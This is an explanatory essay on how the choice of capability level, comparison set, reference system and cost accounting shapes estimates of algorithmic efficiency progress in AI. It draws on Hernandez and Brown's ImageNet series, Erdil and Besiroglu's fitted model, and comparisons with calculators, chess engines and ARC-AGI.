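# Choosing baselines for measuring algorithmic efficiency progress in AI forecasting

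## What algorithmic efficiency means and what must be chosen to measure it

Algorithmic efficiency progress in AI is the decline over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Forecasters care about it because it makes AI cheaper even when chips do not improve and spending does not rise. They estimate how fast the required computation has fallen, then project that rate forward to predict when a future ability will become affordable, and to whom. The estimated rate depends heavily on choices the forecaster makes before measuring anything.

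### Counting computation

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the number of FLOP a developer uses once, to produce a model. Inference compute is the number used each time somebody runs the finished model.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for the research institute's model database, gives a rule of thumb for the compute needed to train and run a neural network. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Running the network once takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data. For example, training a language model with 1 billion parameters on one pass through 20 billion tokens (the words and word-pieces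 it processes) takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Each token the model later reads or writes takes about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP.

When a developer does not publish a model's size, analysts estimate its training compute from the hardware used. ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took about 2,500 chip-days to train; multiplying by the chip's peak speed and an assumed 30% utilisation gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Such estimates are rough, and Epoch AI labels one "confident" if the true value is probably within a factor of three either way.

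### Hardware, spending and algorithms

A developer can afford a better system when chips deliver more FLOP per dollar, its budget grows, or new methods get more out of each FLOP. Forecasters separate these three factors because they have different causes and could stall at different times. A budget stops growing when investors lose patience. A method costs little to copy once it is public, so one laboratory's breakthrough may soon let others catch up, according to a newsletter post from Epoch AI.

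Training costs in dollars reflect cheaper cloud rental, better chips and fuller use of those chips as well as better algorithms, so a fall in cost can greatly overstate algorithmic progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a public contest in which the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, less than a year after the contest was announced. The FLOP needed to reach the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold, over about four years.

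### The measured quantity

Write C(c, t, S) for the least compute with which any procedure in comparison set S, known at time t, reaches capability level c. A procedure here is a program or a method of training one. Progress over a year is the factor by which C falls:

C(c, t, S) ÷ C(c, t + 1 year, S)

As long as the old procedures remain known, C never rises with time. Adding procedures to S can only lower C, and requiring a higher score can only raise it. But either change can make the *rate* at which C falls faster or slower. For example, adding one efficient old program may lower the early value of C far more than the late one, which makes the measured decline less steep. If no procedure known at time t reaches c, C has no finite value and can't be used to calculate a rate.

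Researchers often report a halving time instead of a yearly factor. If C falls by a factor F over T months, it has halved log₂ F times, and the halving time is T ÷ log₂ F. A 16-fold fall in four years is four halvings in 48 months, or one every 12 months. A tenfold fall in three years is 3.3 halvings in 36 months, or one about every 11 months. A halving time of m months means a yearly factor of 2 to the power 12/m, so the eight-month halving time for language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is a yearly factor of about 2.8.

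An error in counting FLOP changes the measured fall by the same factor. If the starting figure for the 16-fold fall is wrong by up to a factor of three in either direction, the true fall is between about 5-fold and 48-fold, and the halving time is between 20 months and under 9 months.

### Five choices

The definition leaves five things for the analyst to settle.

- The capability level is a fixed score on a fixed task, such as 79.1% top-5 accuracy on the ImageNet photograph collection, for which Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold fall in training compute between 2012 and 2019.
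- The comparison set is the list of programs and training methods that may compete for the lowest figure, and it may or may not admit programs whose knowledge people wrote in by hand.
- The reference procedure is the particular earlier program or method against which the analyst measures later ones, and the same new model can look like a great advance on one predecessor and no advance on another.
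- The scale of compute matters because some improvements pay off mainly in large models, as a memory-saving technique named multi-query attention does, while others, such as layer normalisation, help at every size, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.
- The costs counted may include training, use, data and human design work, or only some of these.

C(c, t, S) has symbols for the capability level and the comparison set, but none for what to count as compute. That choice is easy to overlook because the word "compute" seems to settle it.

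Hernandez and Brown count the compute used to train a system but not the compute used to run it, because they care more about which systems people can produce than about how much compute those systems need in use. They also count only the final training run, which can overstate or understate progress. An automated search through thousands of network designs may find one that needs very little compute to train, but their measure leaves out the compute used by the search. It also misses a benefit of some improvements, which make training less sensitive to its settings and so save developers many failed attempts.

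Counting the compute used to run models, as well as to train them, can change how they rank on efficiency. By the rule that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and running takes 2, a model trained in one pass has used as much compute to run as to train once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), a paper on a family of open language models, adds the two amounts together. By that total, most of its models need less compute than a rival family, Pythia, to reach a given prediction accuracy, but only up to roughly 200 billion tokens of use.

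Producing training data can also take computation that an efficiency estimate may leave out. DistilBERT is a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the training compute, a reduction of more than thirtyfold according to Epoch AI. But if the compute used to train BERT is included, the first DistilBERT model took 103% as much compute as BERT.

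Human labour is the hardest input to price, and FLOP counts leave it out. Labour may be nearly the whole cost of a program that experts wrote by hand.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

One of two derived measures common in the literature is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an older method's compute would have to increase to match a newer method's performance. Suppose an old method scores 60% on a test after 10²⁰ FLOP of training, and a new one scores 70% with the same compute. If the old method would need 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to score 70%, the gain is 5.

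Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gave a recipe of this kind for techniques that developers add to a model after its main training. It requires that each budget be spent as well as possible, because otherwise part of the measured gain may only reflect waste in a badly planned earlier run. It is also awkward to apply, because someone must estimate how much compute the old method would have needed, often without running it. Where Davidson and colleagues could not estimate this, they used a lower bound. If the improved model beats an unimproved one that had 20 times its training compute, the gain is more than 20-fold.

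An algorithmic change can reduce the compute needed for training but make a model more expensive to run. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more initial training OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a later model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports Epoch AI's estimate for the switch to reasoning models as about tenfold, and adds that these models cost substantially more to run.

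Their paper expresses the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method with C ÷ f(C) FLOP performs as well as the old method with C FLOP. A single number describes the improvement only if f is constant; otherwise, a reported gain means little unless the amount of compute is given too.

Small differences in score can correspond to large differences in compute. A language model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text, and no model can get its loss below a certain floor. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the part of a modern network's loss above that floor shrank in proportion to compute to the power −0.093. Doubling the compute therefore removes only about 6% of that part, and a technique that removes 20% is equivalent to an elevenfold increase in compute.

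Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. For example, a laboratory might use 10²¹ FLOP on a model this year and 4 × 10²¹ FLOP on another two years later. If better methods by then need a third of the compute for the same result, its effective compute will have grown twelvefold, to 12 × 10²¹ FLOP in this year's terms. In its summary of Hernandez and Brown's work, OpenAI compares this correction to adjusting dollars for inflation.

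Hernandez and Brown applied the idea to the largest AI training runs, whose physical compute grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied that growth by a 25-fold efficiency gain over the same years to get a combined increase of 7.5 million-fold. However, the efficiency gain was measured in image recognition, while the largest runs included systems that played Go and other games. Hernandez and Brown call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper, which seems right.

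*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on effective compute but acknowledges three things that this single number does not capture. Methods may improve more at one scale than at another. The compute needed for existing abilities may fall faster than the frontier of ability advances. Some calculations must run one after another, so extra chips do not speed them up.

### Why sorting is easier to compare than learning

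Computer scientists have compared algorithms for decades without most of this trouble. A simple method for sorting a list of n items may take a number of steps proportional to n², while quicksort, which Tony Hoare published in 1962, takes on average a number proportional to n log n. Ignoring constants, quicksort needs about 100 times fewer steps on a list of a thousand items and about 50,000 times fewer on a list of a million. No single factor describes the improvement even here, but anyone can calculate the factor for any n, because the task has an obvious measure of size and a finished list is either in order or not.

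In image recognition, the answers are approximate, and no known number n measures how hard a photograph is. Hernandez and Brown therefore proposed fixing a score and counting the operations needed to train each model to reach it.

The result therefore depends on how well the experimenter sets up the older method. Gundlach and colleagues used the LSTM, a network design that was standard for language before 2017, as their baseline. A small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with dropout, a setting that earlier researchers had recommended, and a lower loss of 5.9 without it. Keeping dropout would have made the gain from later methods look larger. They acknowledge that better settings for their baselines may still exist, and that searching for them at every scale would cost too much.

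### The pocket calculator

*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager et al., 2025) tested eight leading language models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on nine kinds of numerical task with up to 15 significant digits. The models were told not to use calculators. Nearly all sorted numbers perfectly. The models did well on harder operations, such as multiplication and division, only when they wrote out long reasoning, using between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for one calculation.

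Lecture notes from the University of Illinois (2026) estimate that a language model performs roughly one multiplication per parameter per word, and that the newest large models have about a trillion parameters. The tested models' sizes are not public, and a token is usually a little shorter than a word, so the following comparison is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. At 5,000 tokens, one calculation takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ multiplications. The school method for multiplying two 15-digit numbers takes 225 single-digit multiplications and a comparable number of additions. The model therefore uses around ten trillion times as many operations, or about a trillion times as many if only a tenth of its parameters are active at a time.

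Other options fall in between. Kreitner and colleagues trained small language models on 30 million examples of each task, encoding each number as a single token, and the models learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to call a calculator and other tools. It beat the far larger GPT-3 on mathematics problems, although Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 used 20 times as much training compute.

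If the capability level is "multiplies 15-digit numbers correctly" and the comparison set includes every kind of system, a calculator needs the least compute, and this was true before anyone trained a language model. C has barely changed since then, and advances in language models will not change it. But a calculator cannot read a word problem or decide which numbers to multiply, and a language model uses its parameters for thousands of other tasks, so it is unclear whether the two should be compared.

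## The capability level and the first system to reach it

Hernandez and Brown took their fixed score, 79.1% top-5 accuracy, from AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 result on ImageNet set off the wave of interest in such networks. Top-5 accuracy is the share of test photographs for which a network's five best guesses include the right label. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess, so it is lower.

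### From AlexNet to EfficientNet

Hernandez and Brown trained 15 published networks, including AlexNet, mostly with the example code and suggested settings of PyTorch, a public software library. They recorded how many epochs, or passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, each network took to match AlexNet. They then multiplied the epochs by the photographs per epoch and the operations per photograph. AlexNet took 90 epochs, at 0.77 billion operations to process a photograph once, which comes to 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP with the usual factor of three for training. For a sixteenth network, EfficientNet-b0, they relied on information from its designers. It took 4 epochs at 0.39 billion operations, or 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is 44 times less than AlexNet.

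Six of the networks held the record for least compute at some point. The dates come from OpenAI's summary of the work.

| Network | Date | Epochs to match AlexNet | Billion operations per photograph | Training compute (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Fall since AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61 | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24 | 11-fold |
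| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 13 | 21-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 11 | 25-fold |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6 | 44-fold |

GoogLeNet did 2.6 times as much work per photograph as AlexNet but needed only an eleventh as many epochs. ShuffleNet's designers cut the work per photograph by a factor of 5.5 instead.

The other ten networks never held the record, and two of them, VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50, needed more compute than AlexNet. VGG-11 finished at 86.8% top-5 accuracy, far above AlexNet, but needed more compute to reach every level on the way. ResNet-50 needed about twice as much compute as the older GoogLeNet. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to a size better suited to AlexNet's accuracy, the compute it needed fell by a factor of 2.1. A low capability level therefore favours small networks and hides advances whose main benefit is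 higher final accuracy.

Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold fall to sparser connections, batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside a network as it trains), residual connections (shortcuts past some layers), automated search for designs, and better-chosen sizes. They did not isolate the effect of each change by experiment, and multiplying the separately reported savings does not reliably give the combined saving. The inventors of batch normalisation reported a 14-fold saving at a different accuracy, and GoogLeNet, inspired mainly by sparsity, saved 4.3-fold. The product is 60, but ShuffleNet v2 used both ideas and saved 25-fold.

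The published halving time for training compute is 16 months. Over the same years, Moore's law in its original form would have made hardware 11 times as efficient. The compute needed to run a trained network fell at a similar pace. EfficientNet-b0 matched ResNet-50 after three and a half years with a tenth of the operations per image, which is a halving every 13 months. The training series stops in 2019. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list meant to continue it, had no update later than 1 June 2020 when a software directory checked it in January 2025.

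### Translation, Go and Dota

For other tasks Hernandez and Brown compared pairs of systems, using published compute figures and no retraining.

| Earlier system | Later system | Task | Fall in training compute | Interval | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | Transformer | English–French translation | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| GNMT | Transformer | The same, at a higher score | 9-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
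| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | Go | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | Dota 2, a team video game | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

Seq2Seq, for example, took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ and passed Seq2Seq's score about 20% of the way through, so it needed about 61 times less compute to reach that score (4.0 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (0.2 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸)). AlphaZero's full training run took 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's, and it matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 steps, so it needed about eight times less compute to reach the same level.

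Each of these rates is calculated from two systems, and the Go and Dota figures come mostly from single research groups over short periods. The Dota figure is the least reliable. During the ten months OpenAI spent training the original system, the game's makers changed its balance about every two weeks, while the rerun trained only on the final version. Part of the fivefold saving therefore did not come from better algorithms. The interval is also uncertain. The paper gives two months and OpenAI's summary gives three, which would lengthen the halving time from 25 days to nearly 40.

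GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If the compute needed for the same performance fell fivefold every month, it would fall by an absurd 5¹², or 244 million-fold, in a year. Fits to more language models give lower but still high estimates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the yearly fall at 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025.

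### AlexNet as the starting point

AlexNet sets both the target score and the starting amount of compute, so any compute wasted in its training counts as later progress. It had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs, and the last 28 epochs added 0.3 percentage points. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the measured fall in compute would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold if AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 epochs.

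Stopping AlexNet early changes the rate only slightly. AlexNet and EfficientNet are 83 months apart. A 44-fold fall over that time is 5.5 halvings, or one every 15 months, close to the published 16. With AlexNet stopped early, the fall is 30-fold, which is 4.9 halvings, or one every 17 months. The error is small because the series is long. Over two years at the same underlying pace, stopping AlexNet early would turn a threefold fall into a twofold one and lengthen the halving time from 15 months to 23.

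The settings for the later networks matter more. A network's learning rate controls how far each training step moves its parameters. AlexNet's schedule cut the rate tenfold every 30 epochs, and under a stepped schedule many later networks matched AlexNet at exactly epoch 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown replaced the steps with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet, which often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. GoogLeNet matched AlexNet in 8 epochs on the smooth schedule. If it had taken 31, its efficiency gain over AlexNet would have been 1.1-fold instead of 4.3-fold. EfficientNet's designers also shortened its warm-up, an opening phase with a low learning rate, from five epochs to one for this comparison, and the network then matched AlexNet in four epochs.

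These changes are defensible. Developers choose a network's training settings to get a good final score, so those settings are a poor guide to how fast it can reach a modest one. Hernandez and Brown add that only AlexNet had been heavily optimised for AlexNet's score, and that the AlexNet code they used probably had better starting values than the original, so their figure is, if anything, too low. But one setting accounts for a factor of two to four, which is large relative to the total factor of 44.

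### Raising the level

To see whether the capability level mattered, Hernandez and Brown also looked at ResNet-50's score, 92.9% top-5 accuracy. The compute needed to reach it fell tenfold between January 2015 and May 2019, which they report as a halving every 17 months. They were surprised that this was so close to 16 months. However, OpenAI's published table lists a tenfold reduction beside figures equivalent to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for ResNet-50 and 6.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for its successor, which differ by a factor of 23. If 23 were right, the halving time would be about 12 months.

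Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, took another route and fitted an equation to about a hundred published ImageNet results. It predicts top-1 accuracy as σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) always lies between 0 and 1, and

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(training images)

Compute and images are measured as multiples of AlexNet's. In the formula for C, a year of better algorithms adds as much to C as multiplying compute by e^(0.159 ÷ 0.154), or 2.8, so the compute needed to reach a given C halves about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu average over many resamplings of the data and estimate a halving time of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

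They then used the model to show how much the chosen level could matter.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

They argue that extra compute alone soon brings early methods up to an easy capability level, so better algorithms seem to add little. If the level is hard, early methods might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to reach it, and algorithms appear to explain nearly all of the progress.

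The steep drop comes from a ceiling on predicted accuracy, σ(D), which no amount of compute can exceed. With ImageNet's own training images, the ceiling is 0.856 for the methods of 2012 and 0.878 for those of 2022. Near the ceiling, the compute requirement rises sharply, so a slight rise in the ceiling reduces it a great deal. At 60% accuracy, the ceiling is too far away to affect the rate much. At 88%, no amount of compute is enough for the methods of 2012, so 0.67 months can only describe a period when the ceiling had just risen past that level.

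The ceiling's rise depends on the coefficient 0.019, whose confidence interval runs from −0.036 to 0.089. If the true value is zero, the equation gives the same eight-month halving time at every level below the ceiling, and the tenfold spread disappears. The table illustrates a real problem with measuring progress at a fixed score, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect was in image recognition.

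The choice of first system also changes the share of improvement attributed to algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu compared pairs of networks and divided the improvement from the older to the newer among algorithms, compute and data, averaging over every order in which the three could be updated. Algorithms account for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later network trained with more compute and data.

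### Why retraining and fitting disagree

ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy is about 76%, so both of Hernandez and Brown's levels lie where the fitted halving time hardly changes. Their similar results at the two levels are therefore consistent with Erdil and Besiroglu's. The estimates differ at a single level, where retraining gives a halving time of 16 months and the fitted equation gives under 8.

Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations, but neither explains much. The first is that AlexNet's score is an easy level, which makes progress look slow. But their own table gives 7.7 months at 60%, which is below the score of about 63% that they attribute to AlexNet. The second is that old networks rerun today benefit from better software libraries, which would shrink the measured gap between old and new. But a faster library mostly performs the same multiplications in less time, which doesn't change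 the number of operations. Of their own compute figures, it could affect only those they calculated from chip-hours.

What each pair of researchers compared seems to matter more. Hernandez and Brown stopped training each network partway, at a score its designers had not aimed for, and tracked the network that needed the least compute at each date. Erdil and Besiroglu took networks as their developers had published them, usually trained for high accuracy, and fitted one constant rate to the whole group. They also left out networks designed by automated search. That exclusion matters little here, because even without EfficientNet, the compute required in Hernandez and Brown's series falls 25-fold by June 2018, halving every 16 months.

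There may be no real conflict. The interval of 4 to 25 months includes 16, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out.

### Progress before the count begins

Hernandez and Brown think 44-fold is too low, possibly by a great deal. Their count starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet itself saved over earlier methods. No earlier system had reached its score, but developers could have tried to get there by scaling up, which they define as adding compute, parameters, data and some tuning, without cleverer ideas. If that would have taken far more compute than AlexNet used, then AlexNet was itself a large efficiency gain, like the later ones. They suggest a new capability might represent a gain of 100-fold or more. With a 100-fold gain at the start, the total fall in the compute needed would be 4,400-fold by 2019.

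The reasoning is valid, but it needs an estimate of how much compute the older methods would have required, and Hernandez and Brown give only illustrations. One concerns DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari video games. They guess, without experimental evidence, that scaling it up to match AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go professionals, "could easily have needed 1000x or more" compute.

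Their other illustration is brute-force search, which tries every possibility. A program that sorts 20 items this way may have to go through all 20! (2.4 × 10¹⁸) orderings, while an efficient method needs around a hundred steps. With 30 items, the ratio between the two is many orders of magnitude larger. An analyst can get almost any factor by choosing the length of the list, and the baseline is a method nobody would have used. Hernandez and Brown concede that such astronomical numbers "might not have much meaning".

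There is a little evidence against a large hidden gain in image recognition. In *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman stacked layers of Fisher vectors, a conventional technique that summarises hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. They reported accuracy competitive with deep convolutional networks, the family AlexNet belongs to, with less computation for training. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the work, agreed that training was much faster but noted slightly lower accuracy. However, stacking was a new idea that made the old technique resemble a deep network, so the result doesn't show whether the unstacked version would have reached AlexNet's score with more compute.

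AlexNet's gains over earlier methods had already happened by 2012, so they cannot raise the figure for 2012 to 2019. If 44-fold understates progress during those seven years, the reason must be the higher scores that networks first reached in that period. Hernandez and Brown measured catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to reach a level that some earlier system has already reached. This is the right quantity for predicting when more people will be able to afford an existing ability, but it is much less useful for predicting when a new one will appear.

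### When the older method never gets there

The measured efficiency gain between the same two methods can depend heavily on the capability level at which they are compared. Suppose an older method has an error rate of 10% + 30% ÷ C^¼, where C is compute in units of some small budget, and a newer method has 5% + 30% ÷ C^¼. To reach 20% error, the older method needs 81 units and the newer one 16, a gain of about 5×. At 11% error they need 810,000 and 625, a gain of about 1,300×. At 10.1% the gain is nearly 7 million×. At 10% the newer method needs 1,296 units, but no finite amount of compute is enough for the older one, so the ratio is undefined.

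Whether a real method has such a floor depends partly on what an analyst allows to be scaled up. AlexNet's last 28 epochs took 45% more compute and gained 0.3 percentage points, so longer training alone would not have improved it much. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, 2012 methods can't reach 88% with ImageNet's training images, but they could with more than about 28 times as many. Hernandez and Brown's definition of scaling up allows extra data, so the efficiency gain would be finite under their definition but undefined if the data were held fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against trusting their equation far outside the range of their data, and a forecast for 2012 methods at 88% is well outside it.

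### Comparing whole curves

Hernandez and Brown's remedy is to plot performance against training compute for the old and new methods and compare the curves. A single efficiency factor compares them at only one performance level. Where the old method would need too much compute to reach the level of interest, they propose fitting a scaling law, an equation for how performance improves with compute, and extrapolating from it. This would allow an estimate of the efficiency gain in cases where a breakthrough took the resources required from "totally infeasible" to "merely high", as OpenAI's summary puts it.

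The estimated gain is very sensitive to the fitted slope. If a method's error falls in proportion to compute to the power −0.10, halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much compute. If the true power is −0.09, it takes about 2,200 times as much. Misjudging the slope by 10% therefore changes the estimated gain by more than a factor of two, and the discrepancy grows with more distant targets.

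We can't determine the slope from different developers' past results, because they seldom show how an old method would have performed with more compute. That requires new experiments, which are small because large ones are too expensive. Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments to compare LSTMs with modern Transformers. According to Epoch AI, the efficiency gain was 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and would be over 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP if the curves were extended that far. The LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the larger figure depends on the LSTM's curve keeping the same shape over another million-fold increase in compute.

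## Counting hand-built programs in the comparison

After fixing the capability level, a forecaster must decide which programs to include in the comparison. Adding programs can lower C but not raise it, and can make the measured rate of progress either faster or slower.

### A worked example

Suppose a programmer wrote a program in 2000 that does some task with 10¹⁰ operations. General learners first match its score in 2020, using 10²⁴ operations, and match it with 10²² in 2022 and 10²⁰ in 2024. The old program can't do a harder version of the task, but general learners can, using 100 times as many operations as they use for the original.

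| Level | Comparison set | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | General learners only | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 10²⁰ | 10-fold |
| Easy | General learners and the old program | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | None |
| Hard | General learners only | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 10-fold |
| Hard | General learners and the old program | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 10-fold |

At the easy level, the computation that general learners need falls tenfold a year, halving about every 3.6 months. If the old program is included, the comparison shows no progress. An analyst who compares the newest learner directly with the old program would conclude that 24 years of work produced something 10¹⁰ times worse. At the hard level, including the old program makes no difference, because it could not reach that level with any amount of computation.

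If general learners kept improving tenfold a year, they would match the old program in 2034. The pooled minimum, flat until then, would start falling tenfold a year. A forecaster who extrapolated the pooled series in 2033 would wrongly predict no progress.

Pooling can also make progress look faster. If the programmer had written the same program in 2023 instead of 2000, the pooled minimum would have fallen from 10²⁴ in 2020 to 10¹⁰ in 2024, or more than 3,000-fold a year.

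### Built-in knowledge and Chollet's argument

These figures measure different things. The old program's 10¹⁰ operations are for running it. It used no training compute, but a person had to work out how to do the task, and that work isn't in the table. Most of a general learner's operations go into training, which also teaches it many other tasks.

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. When an engineer solves a puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. Given enough examples, a lookup table that repeats the stored response to the most similar past situation could "solve" any video game, but it would be useless at anything else.

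Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

to a system's score. Priors are the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system already contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training, on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing given the starting system and the simplest program that handles the training examples. A hand-built program contains the whole solution from the start, so its generalisation difficulty is close to zero, and so is its score, however well it plays.

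This is a good reason not to treat a chess program as evidence about learning, but we can't use it to decide how many FLOP to assign to the program. Chollet's formula measures information, and he lists the computation needed to learn a skill and to use it as separate kinds of efficiency. He also concedes that fully measuring prior knowledge is generally impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it.

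Chollet does not object to measuring skill alone when the task itself is the goal. Someone who wants only a chess-playing machine has no reason to care how it produces its moves.

### Three accounting rules

An analyst can count computation in at least three ways. Per-use counting includes only the operations needed to do the task once. Training-plus-use counting adds all the training operations to the operations for every use. Shared-training counting adds only a fraction of the training operations, because the model learned other things too.

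The table applies these rules to three invented systems that each do a task a million times. The hand-built program takes 10¹⁰ operations per use. A small network trained only for this task took 10²¹ operations to train and takes 10¹² per use. A general learner took 10²⁵ operations to train and takes 10¹⁴ per use. The analyst divides the general learner's training operations equally among 100,000 tasks.

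| Rule | Hand-built program | Small network | General learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per use | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10¹⁴ |
| Training plus a million uses | 10¹⁶ | 10²¹ | 10²⁵ |
| Shared training plus a million uses | 10¹⁶ | 10²¹ | 2 × 10²⁰ |

The small network needs 100 times less compute per use than the general learner and 10,000 times less for training plus use, but five times more when the general learner's training is divided among 100,000 tasks. That number of tasks is hard to defend, because nobody knows how to separate the operations that taught a model chess from those that taught it French. With 1,000 tasks, the general learner's share of training would be 10²² operations, and the small network would again need less compute.

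The hand-built program wins under every rule because none of them includes the programmer's labour. Pricing that labour changes the result. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the work of Gundlach and colleagues, gives a 2024 rental price of $3.44 an hour for an H100, a chip with a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, a dollar buys about 10¹⁸ operations. If the program took one person a year, at a cost of $200,000, the same money would buy 2 × 10²³ operations, a thousand times the general learner's total under shared training. People designed the other two systems as well, and a fair account would price their work too, but the cost of designing the general learner could be spread over all 100,000 tasks.

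### Chess engines and calculators

Chess strength is usually given as an Elo rating, in which a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026), a compilation of published results, puts the engine Stockfish 17.1 at 3,653 and the best general-purpose language model, an old version of GPT-3.5, at about 1,800. That gap implies odds of roughly 40,000 to 1, though the exact figure means little because the two ratings come from different pools of opponents. Newer models have not obviously done better. As of July 2026, leading ones rated around 1,150 on a similar scale, and the best of them lost some games by making illegal moves.

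Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, ranked more than 50 language models by their games against an opponent that moves at random, and used an adjustable engine to rate only the top reasoning models. Saplin, in *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, reports that Stockfish dominated the random player even with 0.1 milliseconds per move. A processor core that performs 10 billion simple operations a second performs about a million in 0.1 milliseconds. A language model with a trillion parameters would use 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 100 tokens, which is about 200 million times as many operations.

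Spreading training compute over many uses can't close this gap, because the gap exists even when training compute is left out. The same is true of the pocket calculator's advantage in multiplication.

The effect of pooling on the trend depends on the performance level chosen. If the level is "beats a random player", engines set the minimum and language models do not affect it. At a rating of 3,600, only engines qualify, so the pooled trend is the engine trend. If the task is to explain a lost game to a beginner in plain English, engines do not qualify. None of these series would be of much use for measuring whether language models are becoming more efficient at chess, which requires a chess-playing series that excludes engines.

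The label "hand-built" does not fit modern engines very well either. People wrote Stockfish's search procedure, but since 2020 it has used a small trained network to judge positions. DeepMind trained a 270-million-parameter network that plays without any search and is rated 2,895, according to the same compilation. It is a strong, specialised program, but its skill came largely from data.

### Small networks on ARC-AGI

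Chollet designed the ARC-AGI test to make it harder to achieve skill through training data or built-in knowledge. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task follows a different rule. The tasks used for official scores are secret, so developers cannot solve them first and write the answers into a program.

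In hand-written program search, people define operations such as rotating, recolouring or filling a shape, and a program tries combinations of them until one fits all the examples. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, worked this way and solved about 20% of the hidden tasks. DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter language model from 2025, scored 15.8%, although on a different set of tasks.

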